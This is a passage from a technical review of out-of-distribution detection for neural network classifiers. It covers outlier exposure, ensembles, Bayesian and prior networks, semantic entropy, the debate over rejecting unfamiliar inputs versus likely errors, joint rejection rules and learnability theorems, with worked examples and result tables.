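Designers can add a reject class, meaning "none of these", and train the classifier to assign outliers to it. The system can then reject an input whenever the probability of this class exceeds a threshold, even if another class scores higher. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, this worked less well than outlier exposure with the original classes.

The extra class may cover only inputs that resemble its training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a network trained to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

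Other networks learn to reject inputs without training on outliers. Hasan and colleagues describe SelectiveNet, which has one output for the prediction and another for whether to accept the input. Its loss counts errors only on accepted inputs and adds a penalty if the network accepts less than a required share of all inputs. This teaches the network which normal inputs it tends to get wrong, but gives it no information about unfamiliar ones.

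### A comparison on apple leaves

Shah compared several of these methods on a network that identifies from a photograph whether an apple leaf is healthy or has one of four diseases. The training outliers were 1,600 photographs of unrelated objects, and the test anomalies were images of cars, textures and flowers.

The comparison includes a version of the energy score with its own training loss, which Liu and colleagues had proposed. With s for the energy score, it adds

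max(0, a − s(x))² + max(0, s(x′) − b)²

so training raises the scores of normal images that fall below a and lowers those of outliers above b. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of anomaly, along with the accuracy on leaves, averaged over the five classes.

| Method | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 93.4% | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy, no extra training | 93.4% | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
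| Separate yes-or-no output per class | 94.2% | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy, trained with outliers | 92.3% | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| WOODS | 91.6% | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 |
| Extra class | 94.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Training with outliers greatly improved anomaly detection and reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points. The extra class detected anomalies almost perfectly. Shah treats it as an upper bound because it needs labelled outliers, but outlier exposure and the trained energy score used the same 1,600 photographs. It more likely succeeded because the outliers and the anomalies all show something other than an apple leaf, which a single class can easily cover. A leaf with an unknown disease would be a harder test and more useful to a grower.

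Two other results weaken the case for training with outliers. Replacing the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so that all of them can be low at once, gave much of the improvement without any outliers. In the network with ordinary training, the distance to neighbouring training features detected flowers with an AUROC of 0.81, about as well as outlier exposure did. The features already contained the information, so the ceiling Shah describes is higher than the softmax results suggest. Training with outliers still raised the AUROC of the neighbour distance to 0.98.

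These figures come from a single small network, and the softmax baseline is uncertain. Its AUROC on flowers is 0.58 in Shah's text but 0.415 in the table. Reversing the sign of the score would roughly explain the difference.

WOODS was also hard to train. In early attempts, the weight on the mixed data kept growing until it dominated the loss, and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah had to slow the updates, relax the false-rejection limit from 5% to 10% and cap the weight. Half of the mixed data were outliers, far more than most safety-critical systems would collect in operation.

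### Disagreement between networks

Ensembles don't need training on outlier examples. Many different settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. Networks with these settings give similar answers on inputs like the training data, because they have all learned the same labels, but they may disagree on other inputs.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks (five by default) on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different shuffling of the data. They averaged the networks' probabilities to get the ensemble's prediction. Giving each network its own random sample of the data made the results worse, since such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples.

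The spread of the members' answers can serve as the score. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the standard deviation of the members' probabilities. If five networks give "pedestrian" the probabilities 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.26.

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the memory and computation of one. Dropout at test time avoids the extra memory by using a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units, usually only during training, but here the designer keeps it on in operation and runs the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time. The resulting variants share most of their weights, whereas independently trained networks can arrive at quite different solutions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues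 found that ensembles matched or outperformed dropout. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), many researchers regard ensembles as the best practical way to estimate a large network's uncertainty.

Bayesian neural networks replace each weight with a probability distribution. The designer chooses a prior, which describes plausible weights before training, and the training data update it to a posterior. The exact posterior is too hard to compute for a neural network, so designers approximate it and sample networks from the approximation.

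A cheaper option is to do this only for the last layer. If the weights of class k have covariance matrix Σₖ, the variance of the logit is

Var(zₖ) = h(x)ᵀ Σₖ h(x)

In a simple linear model with N training inputs, unit noise and a weak prior, Σₖ is roughly (N·S)⁻¹, where S is the average of h(x)h(x)ᵀ over the training data. The variance then resembles a Mahalanobis distance. Suppose two uncorrelated features have average squares of 4 and 0.01 in training. An input with the features (2, 0) has a variance of 1/N, while one with (0, 2) has 400/N, because the training data constrain the second weight only weakly. In this model, the disagreement also shrinks as the training set grows, even for inputs unlike anything in it.

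### Splitting the entropy

When the average prediction of an ensemble is uncertain, the members may all be unsure or they may disagree. Entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, separates the two. For probabilities p₁ to p_K, it is

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

in bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when two classes have half each. If p⁽ᵐ⁾ is the prediction of member m, and p̄ is the average over all M members, then

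H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members is often called aleatoric or data uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. It measures how much the members disagree and is called epistemic or knowledge uncertainty.

Take two ensembles with two members each:

| Members' predictions | Average prediction | Total entropy | Expected part | Mutual information |
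|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

A threshold on total entropy treats the two ensembles alike, while a threshold on mutual information rejects only the one whose members disagree. When both members output (0.5, 0.5), the input might show a figure too distant to identify as a pedestrian or a cyclist, and more training data wouldn't help. The split between (1, 0) and (0, 1) suggests that the training data didn't determine how to classify this input. If both members output (1, 0) for a horse, however, all three quantities are zero and the detector accepts the classification.

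Lust and Condurache (2020), in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that in practice it is often impossible to tell which kind of uncertainty caused a given error, and that most methods therefore measure the two together.

### Prior networks

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, aimed to get the same information from a single network. Their prior network outputs a distribution over possible predictions, as if describing a whole ensemble. They used the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter αₖ per class:

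αₖ = exp(zₖ), α₀ = Σₖ αₖ, average prediction = αₖ/α₀

The average prediction is the ordinary softmax, and the sum α₀ determines how tightly the imagined members cluster around it. With two classes, the parameters (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give an average of (0.5, 0.5). For (50, 50), nearly all members are close to that average, and the mutual information is only 0.007 bits. For (1, 1), every possible prediction is equally likely, and the mutual information is 0.28 bits.

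The logarithm of α₀ is the energy score, which ordinary training does not determine. Malinin and Gales therefore train the network to produce a Dirichlet distribution that is sharply peaked at the correct class for normal inputs and flat, with every αₖ equal to 1, for outliers. Their networks outperformed earlier methods on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but this training again needs suitable outliers. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) also lists variants that need no outliers.

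### Small training sets

Bayesian methods should help most when data are scarce, because the prior then matters more and many different networks fit the data. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this on handwritten digits. The table compares the AUROCs of an ordinary network and a Bayesian one, averaged over four collections of anomalies. "Total entropy" for the ordinary network is the entropy of its softmax output.

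| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary / Bayesian | Total entropy, ordinary | Total entropy, Bayesian | Mutual information, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% / 92.6% | 0.468 | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% / 95.2% | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% / 97.9% | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.953 |

The Bayesian network detected anomalies much better than the ordinary network, especially with 500 images, when the ordinary network did slightly worse than guessing. The Bayesian network was also the more accurate classifier, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to the data. Mutual information had no clear advantage over total entropy. Raina and Schmah got their best average results by averaging the logits over the sampled networks and measuring distances to neighbouring training examples. This method reached 0.964 with 5,000 images.

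The Bayesian network's advantage almost disappeared on CIFAR-10, where both networks started from ImageNet weights and were then trained on 5,000 images. Total entropy reached 0.912 with the Bayesian network and 0.905 with the ordinary one. Mutual information fell to 0.687, which Raina and Schmah attribute to an overly simple prior. A designer who can start from a good pre-trained network may therefore gain little from making it Bayesian.

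Each Bayesian score used 500 sampled networks. Raina and Schmah report running times of 0.03 to 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.002 to 0.03 seconds for the ordinary methods. The images were far smaller than those from a car's camera. A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves 0.033 seconds to process each one.

### Disagreement between a language model's answers

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each at random according to its probabilities. Asking the same question several times therefore produces different answers, and their disagreement can serve as a score without training a second network. Different wording doesn't always mean a different answer, though. Semantic entropy, a method from 2023, first groups the answers by meaning. A language model checks whether two answers imply each other, and if they do, they go into the same group. The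 score is the negative entropy of the groups:

s(x) = Σ_g p_g log₂ p_g

where p_g is the share of answers in group g (some versions weight the answers by their probability). Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and ten samples contain "1932" five times, "It opened in 1932" three times and "1935" twice. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.49 bits. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the score is −0.72. Ten different years would give −3.32, and a threshold between these values would accept the first set of answers and reject the second.

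All the samples come from the same model, so semantic entropy corresponds to the total entropy of an ensemble, not to the mutual information. A question with several correct answers gets a low confidence score even if the model has learned all of them. If the model has learned a wrong date and repeats it every time, the entropy is zero and the detector accepts the answer. The method also multiplies the computation for each answer by the number of samples, and comparing the samples adds more.

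## Should a detector reject unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

Most of the results so far come from tests of whether a detector separates OOD inputs from normal ones, whether or not the network answered correctly. Some safety researchers think this is the wrong test. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept a language model's wrong date in reply to an ordinary question about a bridge, and reject an image classifier's correct label for a photograph much brighter than any it was trained on.

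### Judging a detector by the errors it stops

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's job is to stop errors and that researchers should measure exactly that. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the correct answer for x. Every other input is out-of-model-scope, and a perfect monitor rejects those inputs and no others. The scope belongs to one particular network, so retraining the network changes what its monitor should reject. Whether an input is OOD depends only on the training data. In their view, OOD detection is a stand-in for error detection, based on the belief that a network knows what its training data contain and nothing more.

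An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rejects unfamiliar inputs even when the network classifies them correctly, and accepts familiar inputs that the network misclassifies. Rejecting an input from a novel class never discards a right answer, because the network can't give one, but errors on familiar inputs remain.

Guérin and colleagues tested how much this matters, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers as normal data. They paired each with nine sets of anomalies: three collections of novel classes, three kinds of covariate shift (brightening, blurring and pixelation) and three adversarial attacks. They tested a DenseNet and a ResNet on each of the 27 pairings, giving 54 test cases. Since they knew where every image came from, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. In most of the 18 novel-class cases, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger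 share in the covariate-shift and attack cases, where it also rejected many correct answers.

These misses are the network's errors on normal images, which even a perfect OOD detector accepts. Suppose a test has 10,000 normal images, which the network classifies with 93.7% accuracy, and 10,000 images of novel classes, all of which it misclassifies. The detector would miss 630 of the 10,630 errors, or 5.9%. If the accuracy on normal images were 80%, it would miss 16.7%.

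Few systems would encounter as many anomalies as normal inputs. If only one image in a thousand shows a novel class and the classifier is 93.7% accurate, a perfect OOD detector misses over 98% of the classifier's errors, because nearly all of them occur on familiar images.

### Where OOD begins

Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say exactly which inputs are OOD. They brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and recorded the accuracy of a ResNet-34:

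| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original images) | 0.937 |
| 2 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.379 |

At a factor of 2, accuracy has dropped by 13 percentage points, but the network still labels four images in five correctly. The designer of an OOD test has to decide whether these images are anomalies, and the accuracy figures show no natural line between normal and anomalous inputs. If the images count as anomalies, a perfect OOD detector discards about four right answers for every error it stops. At a factor of 4, it discards about three right answers for every five errors.

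One could define a set of images as out-of-distribution (OOD) when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. Guérin and colleagues consider this definition less ambiguous, but it applies to a whole set, and a monitor has to accept or reject individual images.

Their own definition also requires a judgement. They ask whether a heavily brightened picture of a dog still shows a dog. If it doesn't, Ω(x) is undefined, so nobody can say whether the network was wrong. In benchmarks, the picture keeps its original label, which avoids the question.

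### How the target changes the ranking

Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on the 54 cases: the softmax maximum and the energy score, each with and without ReAct, the Mahalanobis distance, and Henzinger and colleagues' boxes. They used a statistical test to check whether one detector in each pair was consistently better. The boxes clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no clear lead in catching OOD inputs. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see when they scored detectors on errors rather than OOD inputs. They chose the thresholds for every detector except the boxes using the test labels, which a designer wouldn't have, so these results compare scores under favourable conditions.

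The target also affects how to build the detector. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should treat these images as normal because they come from the training data, but a detector of errors should not. When Guérin and colleagues built a simple box monitor without misclassified training images, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%. About 68% of its rejections were errors with or without those images.

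### The dispute over altered images

Whether a detector is meant to reject unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers, it should reject novel classes. The two targets differ most under covariate shift, where inputs from known classes look different but the network can still be right. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that treating altered images of known classes as anomalies contradicts a basic aim of machine learning, to generalise beyond the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* adds that designers deliberately make networks insensitive to such changes. Convolutional networks, for example, respond to an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the image.

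Existing detectors often can't distinguish a harmless alteration from a novel class. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) examined seven detectors and found that corrupted images that were still classified correctly often scored as low as images of novel classes, or lower. A threshold strict enough to reject most novel classes would therefore also reject many correct answers.

By contrast, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that some alterations remove information the network needs to answer, yet the network may remain confident. It recommends labelling such inputs out-of-distribution and discarding the predictions.

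Averly and Chao proposed a criterion close to that of Guérin and colleagues, which *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) calls model-specific OOD detection. As *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes it, the detector should look for inputs the deployed model predicts incorrectly, whether the cause is a novel class or a change in appearance. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* offers a looser definition that covers inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize", so engineers could exclude some inputs even if the network handles them well.

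Errors are also harder to detect under covariate shift. *TrustLoRA* (2025) reports that, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, altering the images made wrong answers much harder to separate from right ones.

### The safety case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Before a safety-critical system goes into operation, its developers have to justify the claim that it is safe enough, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by documented evidence. Hodge and colleagues stress that the claims in a safety case apply only within the system's operational design domain. They acknowledge that a system may handle an OOD input safely, but its developers can't guarantee that it will do so outside the design domain.

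If a network makes no errors on 3,000 independent test images, its developers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%, because a network with that error rate would pass the test only 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That bound applies only to images from the same source as the test images. If no test image showed snow, the test puts no limit on the error rate in snow. Similarly, a detector that catches 95% of errors in clear weather may catch far fewer in snow.

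A right answer outside the tested conditions may also be luck. Suppose the ResNet-34 recognises a share k of the brightest images and guesses evenly among the ten classes on the others. Its accuracy is then

k + (1 − k)/10 = 0.379

so k = 0.31, and lucky guesses make up the other 0.07, or 18% of the right answers. At a brightness factor of 2, the same calculation gives less than 3%. Real networks don't guess evenly, so these figures are rough. But a benchmark that counts only errors penalises a detector for rejecting a lucky guess, although the same network could easily fail on the next similar image.

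Error labels are also scarce once a system is in use. Guérin and colleagues say that errors are easy to count, which is true for a labelled data set, but in operation someone usually has to look at the input afterwards and decide what the answer should have been. It is often easier to check whether the conditions were among those tested, since a car's other sensors can record darkness or rain. But Hodge and colleagues note that collecting examples of unfamiliar inputs can be expensive and dangerous, especially when they involve serious accidents.

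Detecting unfamiliar inputs has uses besides rejecting answers. Hodge and colleagues suggest that it can prompt engineers to retrain the network and update the safety case. They also point out that a system may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never seen. A detector that reports only a likely error doesn't distinguish between the two.

Hodge and colleagues argue that a detector should ignore features that don't matter to the task, so it shouldn't reject every unfamiliar input. They criticise researchers who equate "in-distribution" with "safe", and give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. The robot should work equally well under black ceilings, but a detector that reacts to any change might stop it there.

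### A rule that counts both

A system may need to reject both unfamiliar inputs and familiar inputs that it would get wrong. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derived the best rule for this combined problem by comparing the expected losses from accepting and rejecting an input, as Chow's rule does.

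Suppose a wrong answer on a normal input costs 1, accepting an anomaly costs a, rejecting a normal input costs c, and rejecting an anomaly costs nothing. Let e(x) = 1 − max P(k|x) be the probability that the answer is wrong if x is normal. As before, π is the share of anomalies, and p and q are the densities of normal inputs and anomalies. The expected costs at x are then proportional to

accept: (1 − π)p(x)·e(x) + πq(x)·a

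reject: (1 − π)p(x)·c

Dividing both by (1 − π)p(x) shows that the system should reject when

e(x) + β·q(x)/p(x) > c, where β = aπ/(1 − π)

If there are no anomalies, β is zero and this is Chow's rule. If errors on normal inputs carry no penalty, e(x) drops out and the rule becomes Neyman and Pearson's test on the density ratio. In general, the rule compares a weighted sum of the two quantities with a single threshold.

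Suppose 1% of inputs are anomalies and accepting one is ten times as bad as an ordinary error, so β is about 0.1. With c = 0.1, the rule makes these decisions:

| Input | e(x) | q(x)/p(x) | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in clear view | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.03 | accept |
| Distant figure, pedestrian or cyclist | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.16 | reject |
| Horse-drawn cart, labelled "car" | 0.02 | 3 | 0.32 | reject |
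| Cyclist in unusual light | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.12 | reject |

A confidence threshold can reproduce the joint rule only if every input the rule rejects has lower confidence than every input it accepts. The classifier is 98% confident about both the car and the cart, so no confidence threshold can accept one and reject the other. The cyclist in unusual light would pass separate limits of 0.1 on each term but fails on their sum.

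Confidence can rank inputs in the wrong order even when the classifier's probabilities for the known classes are exactly right. Suppose the true probabilities for one image are 0.6 car, 0.2 pedestrian, 0.2 cyclist and 0 horse, and for another they are 0.09 car, 0.005 pedestrian, 0.005 cyclist and 0.9 horse. A classifier with no horse class rescales the other three probabilities to sum to 1. Its confidence in "car" is therefore 0.6 for the first image and 0.9 for the second, so it is more confident about the image that probably shows a horse. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that in some cases no confidence threshold matches the best rule. They add that the maximum logit can also fail, because it contains no information about q.

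The form of the rule doesn't depend much on how the designer states the goal. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, found that the same class of strategies is best for three versions of the goal, based on penalties or on limits to particular error rates.

A later paper, *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024), requires the detector to accept at least a share A of normal inputs. Within that limit, the detector should minimise (1 − α) times the error rate on accepted normal inputs plus α times the share of anomalies accepted. The best rule again applies a threshold to e(x) plus a multiple of q(x)/p(x), but the multiple is now αA/(1 − α), so the designer no longer needs to know how common anomalies are.

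### Putting the joint rule into practice

The density ratio is still hard to estimate. Franc and colleagues proved that no method can reliably learn the best rule from normal data alone if the anomalies can have any distribution. They therefore estimated the ratio by training a second model to tell normal inputs from an unlabelled mixture of normal and anomalous inputs, much as WOODS does.

They tested the rule on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the joint loss (which weights errors and accepted anomalies equally), averaged over all acceptance rates and then over five collections of anomalies.

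| Score | Average joint loss |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 12.7% |
| Estimated density ratio | 14.5% |
| ReAct | 11.8% |
| Softmax and ReAct, added | 11.1% |
| Softmax and estimated density ratio, added | 5.8% |

The density ratio alone did worse than softmax, but adding it to the softmax score cut the loss by more than half. This supports the theory, although the conditions were favourable because half of the mixture was anomalies, and these came from the same collections as the test anomalies. Adding ReAct, which needs no anomalies, helped far less.

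Narasimhan and colleagues had more success with scores computed from normal data alone. On CIFAR-100, they combined the softmax maximum with the sum of the features' absolute values. In one set of tests, this cut the average joint loss from 0.344 to 0.254, with accepted anomalies weighted three times as heavily as errors. But using the residual from ViM as the second score raised the loss on pictures of textures to 0.461, compared with 0.350 for softmax alone. Without examples of anomalies, the designer can't be sure which second score will help.

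### Evidence for choosing a target

The joint rule doesn't settle the dispute over altered images, because it applies the penalty a to every accepted anomaly, even when the network labels it correctly. Guérin and colleagues' target would apply it only when the answer is wrong, so the expected penalty is a·e_q(x), where e_q(x) is the probability of a wrong answer on an anomaly like x. For novel classes, e_q(x) is 1 and the two penalties are the same. For images brightened by a factor of 2, e_q(x) averages about 0.2, so the penalty is about a fifth as large, and rejecting a right answer should be penalized too.

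To choose between rejecting unfamiliar inputs and rejecting likely errors in a particular system, engineers need labelled data from the unfamiliar conditions. For a car that might meet snow, they could build the detector and set its threshold without any snow images, then measure the error rate among the answers it accepts in snow. If enough images show that this rate is as low as in clear weather, they have good reason to reject only the snow images that the network is likely to get wrong. If the rate is much higher, the detector should reject all snow images. If nobody can collect such data, safety is a reason to reject them all too.

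Engineers also need to know whether most errors occur on familiar or unfamiliar images. If nearly all of them occur on familiar images, even a perfect OOD detector will stop very few. The detector could still be worth having if errors on unfamiliar images are much more dangerous than the rest. How dangerous an error is depends on what the system does with the wrong answer.

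## Can a classifier's scores reveal inputs it was never trained to tell apart?

A detector should reject novel classes on either view of its purpose, but whether it can depends on what the network has learned. Training a classifier to tell cars from trucks requires it to learn what distinguishes the two, but not what distinguishes either from a dog. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, argues that this makes the whole approach misconceived and that a better scoring formula cannot fix it.

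Output scores measure how uncertain the network is about which listed label is right, and feature scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Li and colleagues point out that neither score is the probability that the input came from a different source. The network can be uncertain about a normal photograph because it shows two listed objects, and a novel object can have familiar features or receive a confident label.

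### Anomalies with familiar features

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from normal images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with almost the same confidence as for real trucks. The logits are computed from the features, so output scores can't separate inputs whose features coincide.

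To see how far this affects larger networks, Li and colleagues used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier on the networks' features for both normal images and anomalies, then tested it on new examples of each. The anomalies were textures, photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, and images from ImageNet-OOD of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes. Even with anomalies to train on, which a real detector wouldn't have, the linear classifier couldn't clearly separate the harder ones from normal images. Li and colleagues call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC an irreducible error that no feature score can avoid.

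A linear classifier only approximates the best possible score, so that claim is too strong. Suppose a feature is near 0 for normal inputs, −5 for half of the anomalies and 5 for the other half. A linear score gets an AUROC of 0.5, while the distance from 0 separates normal inputs from anomalies perfectly. The shortfall is still a useful estimate of how much information the features lack.

### Useful information among irrelevant features

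Even when the features contain the information needed to detect anomalies, a distance that combines all of them can obscure it. Suppose a network has 100 independent features with variance 1, and anomalies differ from normal inputs only in the first, whose mean is 3 instead of 0. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages 100 for normal inputs and 109 for anomalies, but its standard deviation is about 14 or 15 within each group, so the AUROC is only about 0.67. Using the first feature alone would raise it to 0.97, but without examples of anomalies, the designer doesn't know which feature to use.

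Li and colleagues measured this effect on the same four networks. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the features of normal images and anomalies together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best Mahalanobis AUROC. Using only these directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the transformers, it nearly matched the linear classifier's AUROC.

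The chosen directions didn't transfer to other kinds of anomaly. On one transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the distance worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist photographs. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which try to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only normal data, brought little or no improvement on the transformers. A designer couldn't choose directions this way before seeing the anomalies, so the 10-point gain estimates how much detection would improve if the designer already knew which directions to use.

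### Uncertain normal images and confident anomalies

Li and colleagues tested output scores from 14 ImageNet models on the same three collections of anomalies. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal inputs, the maximum softmax score missed 66.5% of anomalies on average. The maximum logit, energy and entropy scores each missed over 60%. All the methods they tried performed close to chance on the "striped" texture class, because the networks confidently classified the stripes as objects they had been trained to recognize.

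Normal images cause errors too. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and human annotators recorded how many labels fit each one. The networks' predictions were much less confident for photographs with several labels, and output scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. More training wouldn't necessarily help, since confidence should be low when several labels are right.

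Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of normal test pairs. When the anomalies were sentence pairs written about image captions, output scores missed at least 95% of them, no better than a random score. But these pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data, so the model may have answered many of them correctly, and a detector of wrong answers should accept those.

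The scores in these results are poor, but they still carry some information. A score that catches a third of anomalies while rejecting 5% of normal images catches almost seven times as many anomalies as random rejection at the same rate. Uncertainty about the label doesn't directly measure whether an input is anomalous, but it often rises when the input is unfamiliar. An engineer can use that correlation but can't assume it will hold for the next kind of anomaly.

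### Tests of the usual remedies

Li and colleagues found that adding the softmax maximum to the Mahalanobis distance helped on textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines features and logits, was no more consistent. Combining two scores helps when they fail on different inputs, but these scores often failed on the same ones.

Outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most novel classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the natural photographs used as outliers. In the same test, it also lowered accuracy on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.

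Their case against Bayesian methods and ensembles is mainly theoretical. With unlimited training data, they argue, the uncertainty about a model's weights disappears, but anomalies still exist. They demonstrated this by fitting a Bayesian last layer to ResNet-18 features of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network. But the experiment doesn't settle the question for ensembles of whole networks. With unlimited normal data, the members would agree on normal inputs, but they could still disagree about an anomaly, such as a horse, if their inner layers had learned different features.

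Density models had a different problem, because a better description of normal inputs could make detection worse. Suppose normal readings have mean 0, anomalies have mean 2, and both are Gaussian with variance 1. Scoring by the correct density of normal readings gives an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the model's centre far below zero makes it describe normal readings badly, but raises the AUROC to 0.92 because lower readings now always score higher. If the anomalies had mean −2, the same change would reduce the AUROC to 0.08.

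Li and colleagues found this conflict in real features too. They fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class, as the Mahalanobis distance does, and then gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix. As they did this, the fit to normal images got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. In a separate test, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on textures, which it could often restore accurately after the researchers added noise.

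Performance improved only slowly as models grew larger and trained on more data. The largest of the twelve models compared was a version of DINOv2, which learned from a huge collection of unlabelled internet images. Even with its features, the linear classifier trained on both normal images and anomalies had an AUROC below 95% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best real detector did worse. An AUROC below 95% means that the classifier wrongly ranked more than one in twenty pairs of a normal image and an anomaly.

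### When detection can be learned

Experiments can't show that every method will fail. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any learning method could be guaranteed to succeed. The method receives n labelled normal inputs and produces a rule that labels or rejects each new input. If a share α of future inputs are anomalies, the rule's expected loss is

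R(α) = (1 − α)·R_in + α·R_out

where R_in and R_out are its expected losses on normal inputs and anomalies. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if one method approaches the lowest loss its available rules allow as n grows, for every α and every pair of normal and anomalous distributions under consideration.

The method is trained only on normal inputs, so its rule can't depend on α. Its expected loss is therefore linear in α, and it can match the lowest possible loss at every α only if that is linear too. Overlap between normal inputs and anomalies can make the lowest possible loss nonlinear. Suppose half of normal inputs are of type A and half of type B, while half of anomalies are of type B and half of type C. The best rule accepts A and rejects C. Accepting B adds α/2 to the expected loss and rejecting it adds (1 − α)/2, so the right choice depends on α. When 90% of inputs are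 anomalies, accepting B gives a loss of 0.45 and rejecting it gives only 0.05, but more normal data can't show which choice is better.

The first impossibility theorem of Fang and colleagues generalises this example. It applies when the distributions overlap, some available rule makes no errors on normal inputs, and some rule, possibly a different one, makes none on anomalies. A rule that rejects every input satisfies the last condition. The theorem doesn't apply if the normal classes overlap so much that no rule can label them perfectly. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is sometimes learnable in that case.

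Another theorem shows that detection can be impossible even without overlap. It considers all pairs of distributions that don't overlap and assumes that

- the available rules have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs they can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way;
- for every input, at least one rule rejects it;
- there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept.

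Neural networks normally meet these conditions if there are infinitely many possible inputs. A finite VC dimension usually guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable, but it doesn't guarantee this for anomaly detection, because a gap in the training data might contain rare normal inputs or anomalies, and the data fit both possibilities.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on the share of anomalies, so the difficulty lies in ranking the inputs as well as in choosing a threshold.

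Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions. For networks that use a softmax or energy threshold, Fang and colleagues proved that a large enough network can learn to detect all non-overlapping anomalies if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Without further assumptions, a method is guaranteed to be right only about inputs it has already seen. Even if there were only a million normal images, all equally likely, a rule that accepted only those in a training sample of a million random draws would reject 37% of new normal images.

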